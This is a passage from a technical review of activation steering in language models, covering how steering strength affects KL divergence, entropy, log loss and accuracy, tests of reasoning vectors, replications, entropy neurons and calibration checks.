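dF/dα = F(1 − F) × (mean M inside the concept − mean M outside it)

If the difference between the two means were constant, the solution would be the logistic S-curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The difference varies with α, which stretches some parts of the curve and compresses others. The difference is always positive for the target concept, so the concept's probability never falls. The concept can therefore keep becoming more likely after most of its tokens have peaked in probability.

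Other concepts may rise or fall along the way. One that contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M ends at a probability of zero in both directions. (The paper's commentary describes this limit as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.)

### Does steering always make a model worse?

To measure overall performance, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, which here is the log loss on the training text. For small α they prove that

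increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½α² × (average over prompts of the variance of M)

The curve has no term proportional to α, so it is U-shaped with its lowest point at α = 0. The paper concludes that steering "necessarily degrades global performance".

This is the same as the small-α formula for KL because the simplified model assumes perfect training. The increase in log loss is the average of log(P/P_α) under the true probabilities. If the model's probabilities P are the true ones, that average is KL(P‖P_α), which can't be negative. So no intervention can lower the loss in the simplified model, at any strength.

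Real models make mistakes. Let P* be the true distribution of the next token, and suppose that the logits still move by αg. The same calculation gives

change in log loss = KL(P‖P_α) − αδ, with δ = E_{P*}[g] − E_P[g]

δ is the average logit change over the tokens that actually come next, minus the average over the tokens the model predicts. If the model's probabilities are right, δ is zero and only the KL term remains, which raises the loss. If the probabilities are wrong and the vector shifts them toward the correct ones, δ is positive. For small α, the reduction αδ then exceeds the KL term, which grows only as α², so the loss falls.

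Using the small-α formula for KL, the loss is lowest near

α = δ / Var_P(g)

and returns to its starting value at about twice that strength. In the example in the table, δ is 0.55 and the variance is 0.3225, so the estimate is 1.71. The exact optimum is 1.66. For a set of prompts, δ and the variance are averages over the set.

On ordinary text δ is probably small, even for an imperfect model. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output. Training would tend to have already made any constant shift that lowered the average training loss. That argument doesn't extend to a particular task on which the model often errs.

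Task performance sometimes improves at moderate strengths. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) varied the steering strength α from 0 to 0.5 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on commonsense questions and grade-school mathematics exceeded that of the unmodified model over a broad range of strengths, but had begun to decline by 0.5. *Conditional Optimal Bridge* found that moderate strengths improved some methods' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but that larger strengths could hurt performance on the general prompts of UltraFeedback.

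The loss can also be lowest at a nonzero α when the reference represents better behaviour than the model's own. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used the unmodified model, instructed to behave well, to score text from the steered model. With two of its three methods, the steered text's cross-entropy was lowest near the strength that worked best. With the third, this was true for compassion but not for honesty.

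### What happens at extreme strength

In the simplified model, the logits grow without limit. The token with the highest M eventually takes all the probability, and KL keeps growing, almost in a straight line. A transformer behaves differently because it normalises the residual stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the stream after the last layer as

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that the later layers add in response to the intervention. Each of those layers reads a normalised input, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes, and αv eventually dominates the sum. The final normalisation then removes its length. With E as the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, the logits approach

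E · norm(v) for large positive α, and E · norm(−v) for large negative α

Neither expression depends on the prompt, so if the researcher adds the vector at every position, the model ends up with the same next-token distribution whatever the user asked.

The relative strength η gives a rough idea of how quickly this happens. If v is perpendicular to the original stream and we ignore what later layers add, the cosine between the modified stream and v is η/√(1 + η²), where 1 means they point the same way. The cosine is 0.20 at η = 0.2, 0.71 at η = 1 and 0.98 at η = 5.

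All the curves flatten once the output stops depending on α. KL levels off at a finite value, entropy settles at the same value for every prompt, and correct-answer probability becomes whatever the fixed distribution gives each answer. In a four-option test, the model would choose the same letter every time and score about 25 percent if the correct letters were evenly spread. Flat curves at high strength are therefore not evidence that the model has become stable in any useful sense.

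As an intervention gets stronger, output entropy may rise or fall, depending on the intervention. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identified directions in a model's activations that track how surprising the incoming token is. Steering towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and steering towards low surprise lowered it.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They built vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each vector, another language model wrote 500 texts that expressed the concept. The contrasting set was usually 500 texts that the tested model generated from an empty prompt.

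The rise-and-fall pattern appeared across models and concepts. The plots followed the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200, and most of these had peaked at a lower α. The tokens were mostly related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. Because this selection favours tokens that the vector promotes, the plots for positive α are a weaker test of what happens to other tokens.

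In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped near zero steering strength and flattened at large strengths, as the theory predicts. An appendix reports that performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as the strength α of the "evil" vector grew, which shows that the damage extends beyond log loss. But this is weak evidence that all steering harms such tests, because there is no obvious reason why adding an "evil" vector would make correct answers about history or chemistry more likely.

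The S-curve for concepts held less consistently. To estimate a concept's probability, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asked another model whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as more often true than false. The main exceptions were:

- **Early layers.** Steering there gave erratic curves, and the tokens that took over were less often related to the concept.
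- **Harder concepts.** The curves for lying were less clean than those for joy.
- **Degenerate text.** In some ranges of α, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens, and concept words appeared less often.
- **Judging errors.** On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, an early bump in the "evil" curve came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had accepted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of it.

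The judge's instructions also allowed a positive label for a single related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so the concept's curve could stay high after the text became incoherent. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, used a stricter measure on a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, and counted a harmful response only if it was also coherent. Their vector came from a copy of the model that they had trained to write insecure code. The share of harmful, coherent responses rose with strength and then fell as the output degenerated. So whether a behaviour seems to level off or peak can depend on whether the measure requires coherent text.

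### Why capability falls

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage based on the activation manifold, the limited region of activation space that a model's activations normally occupy. The later layers learned to process activations from that region. A weak intervention leaves an activation in or near it, while a strong one pushes the activation to places where the later layers no longer work reliably.

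They tested this account on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using pairs of completions that expressed opposite tendencies, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They tracked two quantities:

- **Preference** is the log of the ratio between the two completions' probabilities.
- **Utility** is log(u/(1 − u)), where u is the sum of the two probabilities. It stands for the ability to produce a sensible response of either kind.

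As strength increased, preference changed linearly at first, then curved and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined on both sides before levelling off.

To describe these shapes, they multiply the effect of steering by a decay factor

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the activation lies on the manifold, L sets how far it can move before the damage becomes serious, and p sets how steep the decline is. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The fitted curves are

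- preference = (kα + β) D(α) + b
- utility = βD(α) + b

with different values of β, b and the decay parameters in each, and k as the slope of the straight part. For steering vectors, the fits gave an R² of 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and 0.97 to 0.99 for utility.

These fits are better evidence for the shapes of the curves than for their cause. With nine free parameters for preference and eight for utility, the formulas can fit many smooth curves, and the experiment did not measure how far any activation was from the manifold. Other causes could produce the same shapes. A constant logit shift gives a straight line in preference, and normalisation flattens both curves at large strengths. Utility depends on the probability of two fixed texts, and most vectors will lower that probability if the model already predicted the texts well. Xu and colleagues saw utility rise slightly at some small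 nonzero strengths, which the αδ term allows.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* provides more direct support. It trained a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise, on a language model's activations. After steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it used the diffusion model to move the altered activations back towards typical ones while preserving their meaning. Over a range of steering strengths, this gave a better trade-off between expressing the concept and writing fluently than steering alone did. This suggests that part of the damage comes from activations leaving their usual region.

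### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues draw a two-step rule from their results for choosing the intervention's strength. The researcher first finds the largest strength that doesn't cause clear degeneration. Signs of degeneration are that probability concentrates on a few tokens or that outputs hardly depend on the prompt. The researcher then chooses the strength, up to that maximum, that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

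The first step needs outputs from several unrelated prompts, because low entropy on one prompt may only mean that the model knows the answer. If the output distributions are nearly identical across these prompts, the output depends on the vector rather than the prompt.

Raj's experiments are an example of the second step. For each of the 56 combinations of seven behaviours, four models and two signs of α, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the estimated loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within a limit. Raj then tested the chosen strengths on new questions.

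| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable nonzero strength | Still within the limit and effective on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

Under the strictest limit, the change in behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from missing the accuracy limit. Some of these failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real damage, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. Even so, a strength that barely meets a quality limit on the questions used to choose it may well miss that limit on others.

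## What happened when all three were measured on reasoning tasks?

When Højer and colleagues took all three measurements on reasoning tasks, every model became more accurate at some intervention strength. The measurements often changed in ways the researchers had not predicted, but most of these surprises follow from the formulas above.

### The models and the tasks

Two of the models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, came from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The third was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions.

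The simplest task was indirect-object identification, in which the model is given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to" and should continue with "Mary". The two names appeared in either order, in a normal and a long version, with 2,000 examples for each of the four combinations. Task 15 of bAbI, a set of synthetic reading puzzles, requires a short deduction, such as working out what Gertrude is afraid of if she is a mouse and mice are afraid of wolves. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, for which the model writes out a solution before giving its answer.

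The Pythia models could not solve bAbI or GSM8K adequately, so Højer and colleagues ran them only on the names task. That task was too easy for Mistral, which they ran only on bAbI and GSM8K. Any contrast between Pythia and Mistral could therefore come from the model or from the task. They report all three measurements for the names task and bAbI, which have one-word answers. For GSM8K they report accuracy, KL and entropy but not correct-answer probability.

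### What the vector may have captured

For the positive examples, Højer and colleagues attached the correct answer to each question and recorded the activation at the last token. Negative examples were harder to find. The researchers considered asking the model for a wrong answer, but a model that gives one on request may be reasoning well. Questions the model had got wrong were a better source, though some of those answers were only unexpected, such as "John gave the groceries to Carl", which still makes sense.

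Strings of random characters avoid both problems, but the contrast they provide has little to do with reasoning. A direction that separates a solved problem from 75 random letters may represent only that the text is English, or that it looks like a question with an answer.

Principal component analysis (PCA) adds another difficulty. Write the difference between the activations in pair i as

d_i = m + e_i

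where m is the average difference and e_i is the part that varies from pair to pair. Standard PCA subtracts the average before it looks for the direction of greatest variance, so m drops out. The first component then depends only on how the pairs differ from one another. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) avoids this by reversing half of the differences before applying PCA. The average of the combined set is then close to zero and its covariance is about mmᵀ + Cov(e), so m counts again.

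Højer and colleagues' formula applies PCA to differences that all run from negative to positive. If their software centred the data, as is usual, the vector may not point from bad reasoning to good reasoning.

### Predictions and results

They added the vector at the middle layer, with α from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for the Pythia models and from −3 to 3 for Mistral. They plot the results as curves and describe most of the changes in words, without a table of accuracies.

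| | Prediction | Pythia-1.4B, names | Pythia-2.8B, names | Mistral, bAbI | Mistral, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rises if the vector works | Slightly higher at positive α | Slightly higher, with the best α varying by condition | Higher | Higher at negative α, along a jagged curve |
| KL | Grows in a straight line | Fairly stable at positive α, much higher and more erratic at negative α | Quadratic in both directions | Quadratic | Tends to rise and fall with entropy |
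| Entropy | Falls as accuracy rises | Falls slightly as accuracy rises, and much further towards α = −1 | Falls slightly | Drifts upwards | Tends to rise and fall with KL |
| Correct-answer probability | Rises with accuracy | Small rise | Minute rise | Plotted but not discussed | Not reported |

The quadratic KL curves are what the small-strength formula predicts for any vector. The lopsided curve for Pythia-1.4B is more informative, because the two signs of α give different KLs only from the α³ term onward:

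KL at α − KL at −α ≈ α³ ( E_P[(g − E_P[g])³]/3 + Cov_P(g, q) )

Here g is the logit change per unit of strength and q comes from the curvature of the later layers, as before. A large gap between the two sides means the small-strength formula has stopped working. Such a gap is a more direct warning than the sudden spike in KL that Højer and colleagues looked for.

The entropy of Pythia-1.4B supports the same conclusion. When α is close to zero, the change in entropy is proportional to α, so if entropy falls on one side of zero, it should rise on the other. Here entropy fell towards both ends of the range. Højer and colleagues suggest that negative strengths pushed probability onto a specific wrong token. This is plausible, since a strong enough vector concentrates the output on whichever tokens it boosts most. But entropy would also fall if the model answered with the other name in each sentence,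 such as "John" instead of "Mary". The model would then still be using the prompt, but picking the wrong person.

The results of the names task on Pythia-2.8B give a reason to doubt that the vector improved reasoning. Højer and colleagues derived the vector from sentences where the right answer is the first name mentioned. It helped mostly on sentences where the right answer is the second name, and they conclude that it carries information about position. A vector that shifted the model's preference from the first name to the second would produce this gain without making the model better at working out who gave what to whom. Such a vector should also lower accuracy on sentences where the first name is right, but the drop would be hard to see if the model already answered nearly all of those correctly by a wide margin.

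### Why accuracy and entropy could rise together on bAbI

Mistral became more accurate on bAbI while its entropy rose, which Højer and colleagues had not expected. One explanation is that the vector corrected answers the model had been confidently wrong about.

The vector might also have removed a bias towards one answer. Suppose a task has four possible answers, each correct on a quarter of the questions. The model's logits are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest, except that it always adds 1.5 to "wolf", so it answers "wolf" every time. Now suppose an intervention's only effect is to subtract 1.5 from the logit of "wolf" on every question.

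| | With the bias | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 100% |
| Average probability of the correct answer | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Average probability of the chosen answer | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Average entropy | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| Average KL from the biased model | 0 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rises sharply, entropy rises and correct-answer probability barely changes. The accuracy gain is real, but the model's deductions have not improved. The model already favoured the correct answer over the other two, but the bias hid this. A fixed steering vector is well suited to correcting such a bias because it pushes in the same direction on every question. Counting how often Mistral chose each animal with and without the vector would show whether this happened on bAbI.

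Højer and colleagues scored accuracy only among the answers in the dataset, but they do not specify which tokens their entropy formula covers. If it covers the whole vocabulary, entropy could also have risen because of tokens that were never permitted answers, such as words that begin a longer reply.

The same example helps explain the minute gains in correct-answer probability on the Pythia models. Accuracy rises when the correct answer becomes more probable than the top wrong answer, and a small shift is enough if the two start close together. Average probability can also stay nearly level because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In the example, the correct answer's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.48 on questions where that answer is "wolf", and rises from 0.30 to 0.48 on the rest. A small average gain can therefore come from a useful intervention or from one that mostly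 raises the correct answer's probability on some questions and lowers it on others.

### Which probability did they average?

The printed formula for correct-answer probability refers to the predicted answer, which would make it a measure of confidence. This matters in the "wolf" example, where the probability of the chosen answer falls from 0.57 to 0.48 when the bias disappears, while the probability of the correct answer rises.

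The results that Højer and colleagues describe fit a measurement of the correct answer's probability better than one of the probability of the model's top answer. On Pythia-1.4B, entropy was lowest near α = −1. The top answer usually has a high probability when entropy is low, so a plot of that probability should have risen most near α = −1. Højer and colleagues instead describe a small increase in the probability of the correct answer at positive α. This evidence is indirect, so anyone who reuses the measurement should check that the code looks up the correct label and not the model's choice.

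### The gain on GSM8K

On GSM8K, Mistral became more accurate at negative strengths. The vector was meant to point towards good reasoning, but it is a principal component, so its sign is arbitrary. The steering software *EasySteer* (2025) fixes the sign by comparing how far the positive and negative examples lie along v, and reverses the vector if the negative ones lie further. Højer and colleagues describe no such step, so their negative optimum is not a fault, nor is it evidence that they moved the model towards its state when it reasons well, because nobody has established which end of the vector corresponds to that state.

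The curve was jagged, which Højer and colleagues read as a sign that the model's representations were not very robust to the intervention. If they used the same questions at every strength, the jumps come from individual answers changing between right and wrong, not from some samples being harder than others. In a long solution, a slight change in the logits can replace one token, and everything after it may then differ, so accuracy can jump even though the logits change smoothly with α.

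The example transcripts show this. One problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 blue bolts and half as many white ones. Unmodified, Mistral added half a bolt and answered 2.5. At α = −2.6, it began the same way but then wrote that half of 2 bolts is 1 bolt and correctly answered 3. In another problem, a candle burns from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. The unmodified model counted five hours, while the steered model correctly counted four. An appendix gives an example with the opposite result at α = 3. Unmodified, Mistral correctly reduced 180 downloads by 30 percent to 126, but with the vector it wrote 120 and got the total wrong.

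All three steered solutions are coherent, so the vector did not just collapse the output onto a few tokens. They are weaker evidence of better reasoning, because one slip appeared or disappeared in each, and a disturbance unrelated to reasoning would also correct some slips and introduce others. The important measure is the fraction of changed answers that were improvements, called f in the analysis of quantised models, but Højer and colleagues do not report it.

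The text is much more coherent than one would expect from an intervention this strong. They had scaled the vector to the length of the model's activations, so α = −2.6 should correspond to a relative strength of about 2.6. By the earlier rough formula, the cosine between the modified stream and the added vector would then be 0.93, and the original activation would contribute little to the direction of the next layer's input. Perhaps the later layers restored much of the lost information, or the activations during generation were longer than those used for scaling. Measuring the length of the stream while Mistral wrote its solutions would help decide between these explanations.

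The size of the gain is also uncertain. If about half the answers are correct, accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 test questions and 1.4 points with GSM8K's full test set of 1,319. Højer and colleagues describe no separate set of questions for choosing α, so the highest accuracy on a jagged curve will tend to overstate the benefit. They also don't describe a comparison with random directions.

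### Transfer between tasks

A vector derived from bAbI raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K almost as much as one derived from GSM8K itself, and the GSM8K vector improved accuracy on bAbI. This is the most interesting result because correcting the model's preference among animals could not help it with arithmetic. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that vectors for several types of logical reasoning each improved performance on GSM8K.

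In *Improving reasoning in language models via representation engineering*, Højer and colleagues infer that the vector captures part of the processing a model does when it solves reasoning problems. They go further and suggest that reasoning is no different from the other information processing language models do.

The transfer between tasks may reflect something other than better reasoning, because the two tasks also share a format. In both, the examples consist of a question followed by its correct answer, and the contrast may be random text. A vector that made Mistral follow this format more closely, or spell out one more step, could help on both. The robe transcript would fit that explanation, since the steered solution differs by an extra clause that works out half of 2. The cosine between the two vectors would be easy to compute, and if they point in nearly the same direction, the transfer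 shows only that one vector helped on two tasks.

### Have later experiments found the same gains?

Three papers from 2026 tested similar vectors on mathematics problems. They compared accuracy, so their results are evidence about the size of the gain but not about the pattern in the other measurements.

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a replication. It followed the published method, with random characters as the contrast, and used it as a baseline for its own method. It searched over settings for each method and reported the best result. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (Wang, Ma and Xu, 2026) contrasted step-by-step solutions with direct answers and fixed the strength at 1. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contrasted correct solutions by GPT-5.1 with the tested model's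 own. It chose the strength using 60 problems from MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, and tested it on 280 others. The table gives the PCA vector's accuracy in percent from each paper.

| Contrast | Model | Test | Unmodified | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved problems and random characters | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 82.41 | 83.85 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 85.89 | 85.97 |
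| Step-by-step and direct answers | Mistral-7B (base) | GSM8K | 11.32 | 14.52 |
| | Gemma-7B | GSM8K | 21.62 | 24.72 |
| | Qwen1.5-4B | GSM8K | 49.26 | 49.74 |
| | Phi-1.5 | GSM8K | 5.69 | 5.84 |
| GPT-5.1's solutions and the model's own | Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 81.43 | 82.86 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 48.57 | 49.64 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | MATH500 | 50.36 | 49.64 |

Eight of the nine changes are positive, but most are tiny. In the near-replication, Qwen answered 19 more of the 1,319 questions correctly, and Llama answered one more. The same vectors slightly lowered both models' accuracy on MATH500. Li and colleagues also amplified randomly chosen neurons, which raised GSM8K accuracy to 82.86 on Qwen and 86.20 on Llama. The Llama result was better than the vector's. This is not a matched control, because scaling neurons differs from adding a vector, but it shows that an arbitrary intervention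 can produce changes of about this size.

The gains of about 3 points on Mistral and Gemma-7B are more convincing, because nobody picked the strength to suit the test. A simple explanation is that a vector from direct answers towards step-by-step solutions can make these models write out the steps. They were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and often gave direct answers without working. Wang and colleagues call the improvements from such vectors marginal. When they varied the strength of a related vector, obtained from a logistic-regression classifier, accuracy improved up to a strength of about 2, then fell below that of the unmodified model.

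The interventions had mixed results on other tests. Cai and colleagues applied the settings they had chosen on MATH500 to AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition with 30 problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 10.00 to 26.67 percent, or five more correct answers, while Llama's fell from 6.67 to 3.33 percent, or one fewer. In the near-replication, a vector derived from MATH500 improved Qwen's accuracy by about 1 point on GSM8K and 2.4 points on programming problems, but a vector derived from programming problems slightly lowered its accuracy on commonsense questions.

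### Is there one direction for reasoning?

Small gains may mean that researchers have not yet found the best vector, or that no single vector can produce a large gain. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found evidence for the second possibility using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. For each question, they let the model write out a solution, then copied its activations one at a time into a run where it had to answer directly. Some, but not all, of the copied activations produced the correct answer.

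They built a direction for each question from the averages of these two groups, then rotated the last activation of the direct prompt onto it. Average accuracy rose from 46 to 85 percent on Llama and from 52 to 86 percent on Qwen. When they averaged the directions within each task and applied the result to every question, accuracy was 46 percent on Llama and 50 percent on Qwen, no better than without the intervention.

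The method that produced the high scores is not usable in practice, because building each direction required the correct answer to the question being tested. Much of the information in the directions may simply be that answer, which would explain why so little remains after averaging. The experiment also replaced the direction of a single late-layer activation, whereas Højer and colleagues added their vector at the middle layer.

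Activations that led to correct answers still had something in common across tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a linear classifier on each task to tell these activations from those that led to wrong answers, and the classifiers did better than chance in 587 of 600 pairings with another task. On Llama, the average score between tasks of different types was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But shifting the activations for every question along an average direction did not raise accuracy.

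## What does it mean when entropy falls but accuracy does not rise?

Højer and colleagues treated a fall in entropy without a rise in accuracy as a sign that an intervention might be working in unintended ways. Several changes can produce this pattern. The intervention may only make the model more confident in the answers it already preferred. It may make the model confident in a wrong answer, or make it produce the same few tokens on every prompt. Or it may correct some answers and make as many others wrong. Entropy and accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, but other measurements from the same runs can.

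### Telling the explanations apart

| | Top answers | Correct-answer probability | Outputs on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Unchanged | Moves as it would at a lower temperature | Still differ |
| Commitment to a wrong answer | Wrong answers stay wrong | Falls further than a lower temperature would take it | Still differ |
| Collapse | The same few tokens | Depends only on which answer is correct | Nearly identical |
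| Cancelled gains | Change in both directions | Rises on some questions, falls on others | Still differ |

Sharpening is the easiest to test, because a lower temperature reproduces it. For each question, the researcher lowers the temperature of the unmodified model until its output distribution, P_T, has the same entropy as the steered model's distribution, P_α. If the intervention only sharpened the output, KL(P_T‖P_α) is zero. A large value means the intervention also moved probability in ways that no temperature change could.

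The same comparison helps to identify commitment to a wrong answer. A fall in correct-answer probability isn't enough to show this, because sharpening also lowers it on many questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5, the correct answer 0.3 and another wrong answer 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08. A temperature change that reached the same entropy would have left the correct answer with about 0.17, so the intervention favoured the leading wrong answer more than sharpening would.

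For collapse, the useful comparison is between prompts. Let P̄ be the average of the output distributions over a set of unrelated prompts. Then

I = H(P̄) − (average of H(P_α) over the prompts)

measures how much the output depends on the prompt. Take four prompts with four different correct answers. A model that gives 0.85 to a different answer each time, and 0.05 to each of the others, has an average entropy of 0.588 and an I of 0.80. If it gives 0.85 to the same answer every time, the average entropy is still 0.588, but I is zero. This measurement could help explain the drop in Pythia-1.4B's entropy at negative strengths, where the model may have collapsed onto a fixed token or simply picked the other name in each sentence.

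Counting the answers that flipped in each direction shows whether gains and losses cancelled out, as they did in the quantised models. The researcher can then check whether the questions that improved differ systematically from those that got worse. A vector that helps with one type of question and harms another may be useful if it can be applied selectively.

Entropy can fall without accuracy rising for more than one reason, even within a single experiment. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one problem at a time, rewarding only low entropy. On 22 problems, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. On the other three, the top answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. Training changes the weights, so this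 isn't an activation intervention, but it shows what can happen when entropy alone guides the change.

### How an intervention can change confidence alone

Pure sharpening is plausible even though a steering vector doesn't set a temperature, because language models contain components that act almost like a temperature control. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a small group of neurons in the last layer, known as entropy neurons. Each can add a large vector to the residual stream with almost no direct effect on the logits.

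This is possible because the matrix E, which turns the final vector into logits, maps some directions to nearly zero. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no influence on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions.

They affect the output through the final normalisation layer. Split the final residual stream into a part that E can read, of length a, and a part that it can't, of length b. Normalisation fixes the length of the whole, so the logits are proportional to

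a / √(a² + b²)

Increasing b shrinks all the logits by the same factor, as a higher temperature does, and reducing b enlarges them. Suppose a and b are equal and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. An intervention that removes the unread part multiplies the logits by √2. The top token's probability rises from 0.665 to 0.768 and entropy falls from 0.832 to 0.656, but the tokens' ranking doesn't change.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by fixing each neuron's activation at its average value. They measured the effect on the loss twice, first letting the normalisation scale respond and then holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, with up to 7 billion parameters.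 Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide further support in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced GPT-2's normalisation layers with fixed linear operations and briefly retrained the models, after which the entropy neurons were inactive.

When GPT-2 Small reads a passage for the second time, it becomes very confident about each next token, and one entropy neuron reduces that confidence. Preventing this neuron from rising above its usual activation cut the output entropy by up to 70 percent. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented much larger losses when it was confidently wrong. A steering vector that happened to silence such a neuron would lower the output entropy but also remove this protection against large losses.

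Researchers can test a steering vector in a similar way by recomputing the steered model's logits with the normalisation scale from the unmodified run. If most of the fall in entropy disappears, the vector lowered entropy mainly by changing that scale.

Entropy neurons can affect a model's answers as well as its confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradicted what they had learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They then replaced the activations of the entropy neurons with average values. Some answers changed, mostly towards copying the false statement. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5, 2.5 percent of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge switched to copying, compared with 0.3 percent for random sets of neurons. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2 percent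 of such answers switched. So even an intervention that works mainly through entropy neurons needs a check for changed answers.

Confidence can also change in other ways. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. These move the output towards or away from overall token frequencies in text, which changes entropy and can also reorder the answers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a base model and its post-trained versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so those neurons could not explain the differences in confidence between the models.

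### The calibration test

Lower entropy is justified if the model has become correspondingly better at predicting the answer. We can check this by comparing entropy with log loss, the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct answer. If the model is calibrated, each answer x is correct with probability P(x), so the expected log loss is −Σ P(x) log P(x), which is the entropy. The two should therefore be equal when averaged over many questions. If average log loss is higher than average entropy, the model is overconfident, and if it is lower, the model is underconfident.

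The table shows one model at three temperatures. The model chooses among four answers, one of which is correct, and gives the correct answer the highest probability on 70 percent of questions. The three less likely answers have equal probability.

| Temperature | Top answer's probability | Accuracy | Entropy | Log loss | Correct-answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.81 | 0.40 | 70% | 1.332 | 1.124 | 0.34 |
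| 1 | 0.70 | 70% | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 70% | 0.284 | 1.227 | 0.67 |

From the first row to the second, entropy falls without any gain in accuracy, but the change is an improvement because the model was underconfident. From the second row to the third, entropy falls again but log loss rises, because the model now assigns its top answer a probability of 94 percent, and that answer is right only 70 percent of the time.

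Correct-answer probability rises at both steps, so it does not reveal the overconfidence. As the temperature approaches zero, the top answer's probability approaches 1, so the average correct-answer probability approaches the accuracy. Sharpening therefore tends to raise this average when it starts below the accuracy. A small rise in correct-answer probability together with a fall in entropy, as Højer and colleagues saw on Pythia-1.4B, may reflect only added confidence. Log loss can reveal overconfidence because it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

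The calibration test has an exact connection with temperature. Let β be 1 divided by the temperature, so that a higher β means a sharper distribution. With logits z, the log loss on a question is log Σ exp(βz) − βz_c, and the entropy is log Σ exp(βz) − βE[z]. Subtracting one from the other gives

log loss − entropy = β(E[z] − z_c) = β × d(log loss)/dβ

When average log loss is above average entropy, further sharpening would raise log loss and a higher temperature would lower it. Average log loss equals average entropy at the temperature that minimizes log loss.

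This suggests a fairer way to compare a steered model with the unmodified one, by finding the best temperature for each on a separate set of questions and comparing their log losses at those temperatures. If the steered model still has the lower log loss, the intervention has improved its predictions in a way that a single temperature change could not. If the log losses are the same, any apparent gain may come only from a change in confidence. All three rows of the table have the same best log loss, 0.940, because they describe the same model.

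Equal averages don't prove that a model is calibrated, since overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. A few extreme mistakes can also dominate the average log loss. When Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 XL, its mean loss on one text collection rose from 2.44 to 130, while its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. They attribute the high mean to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences.

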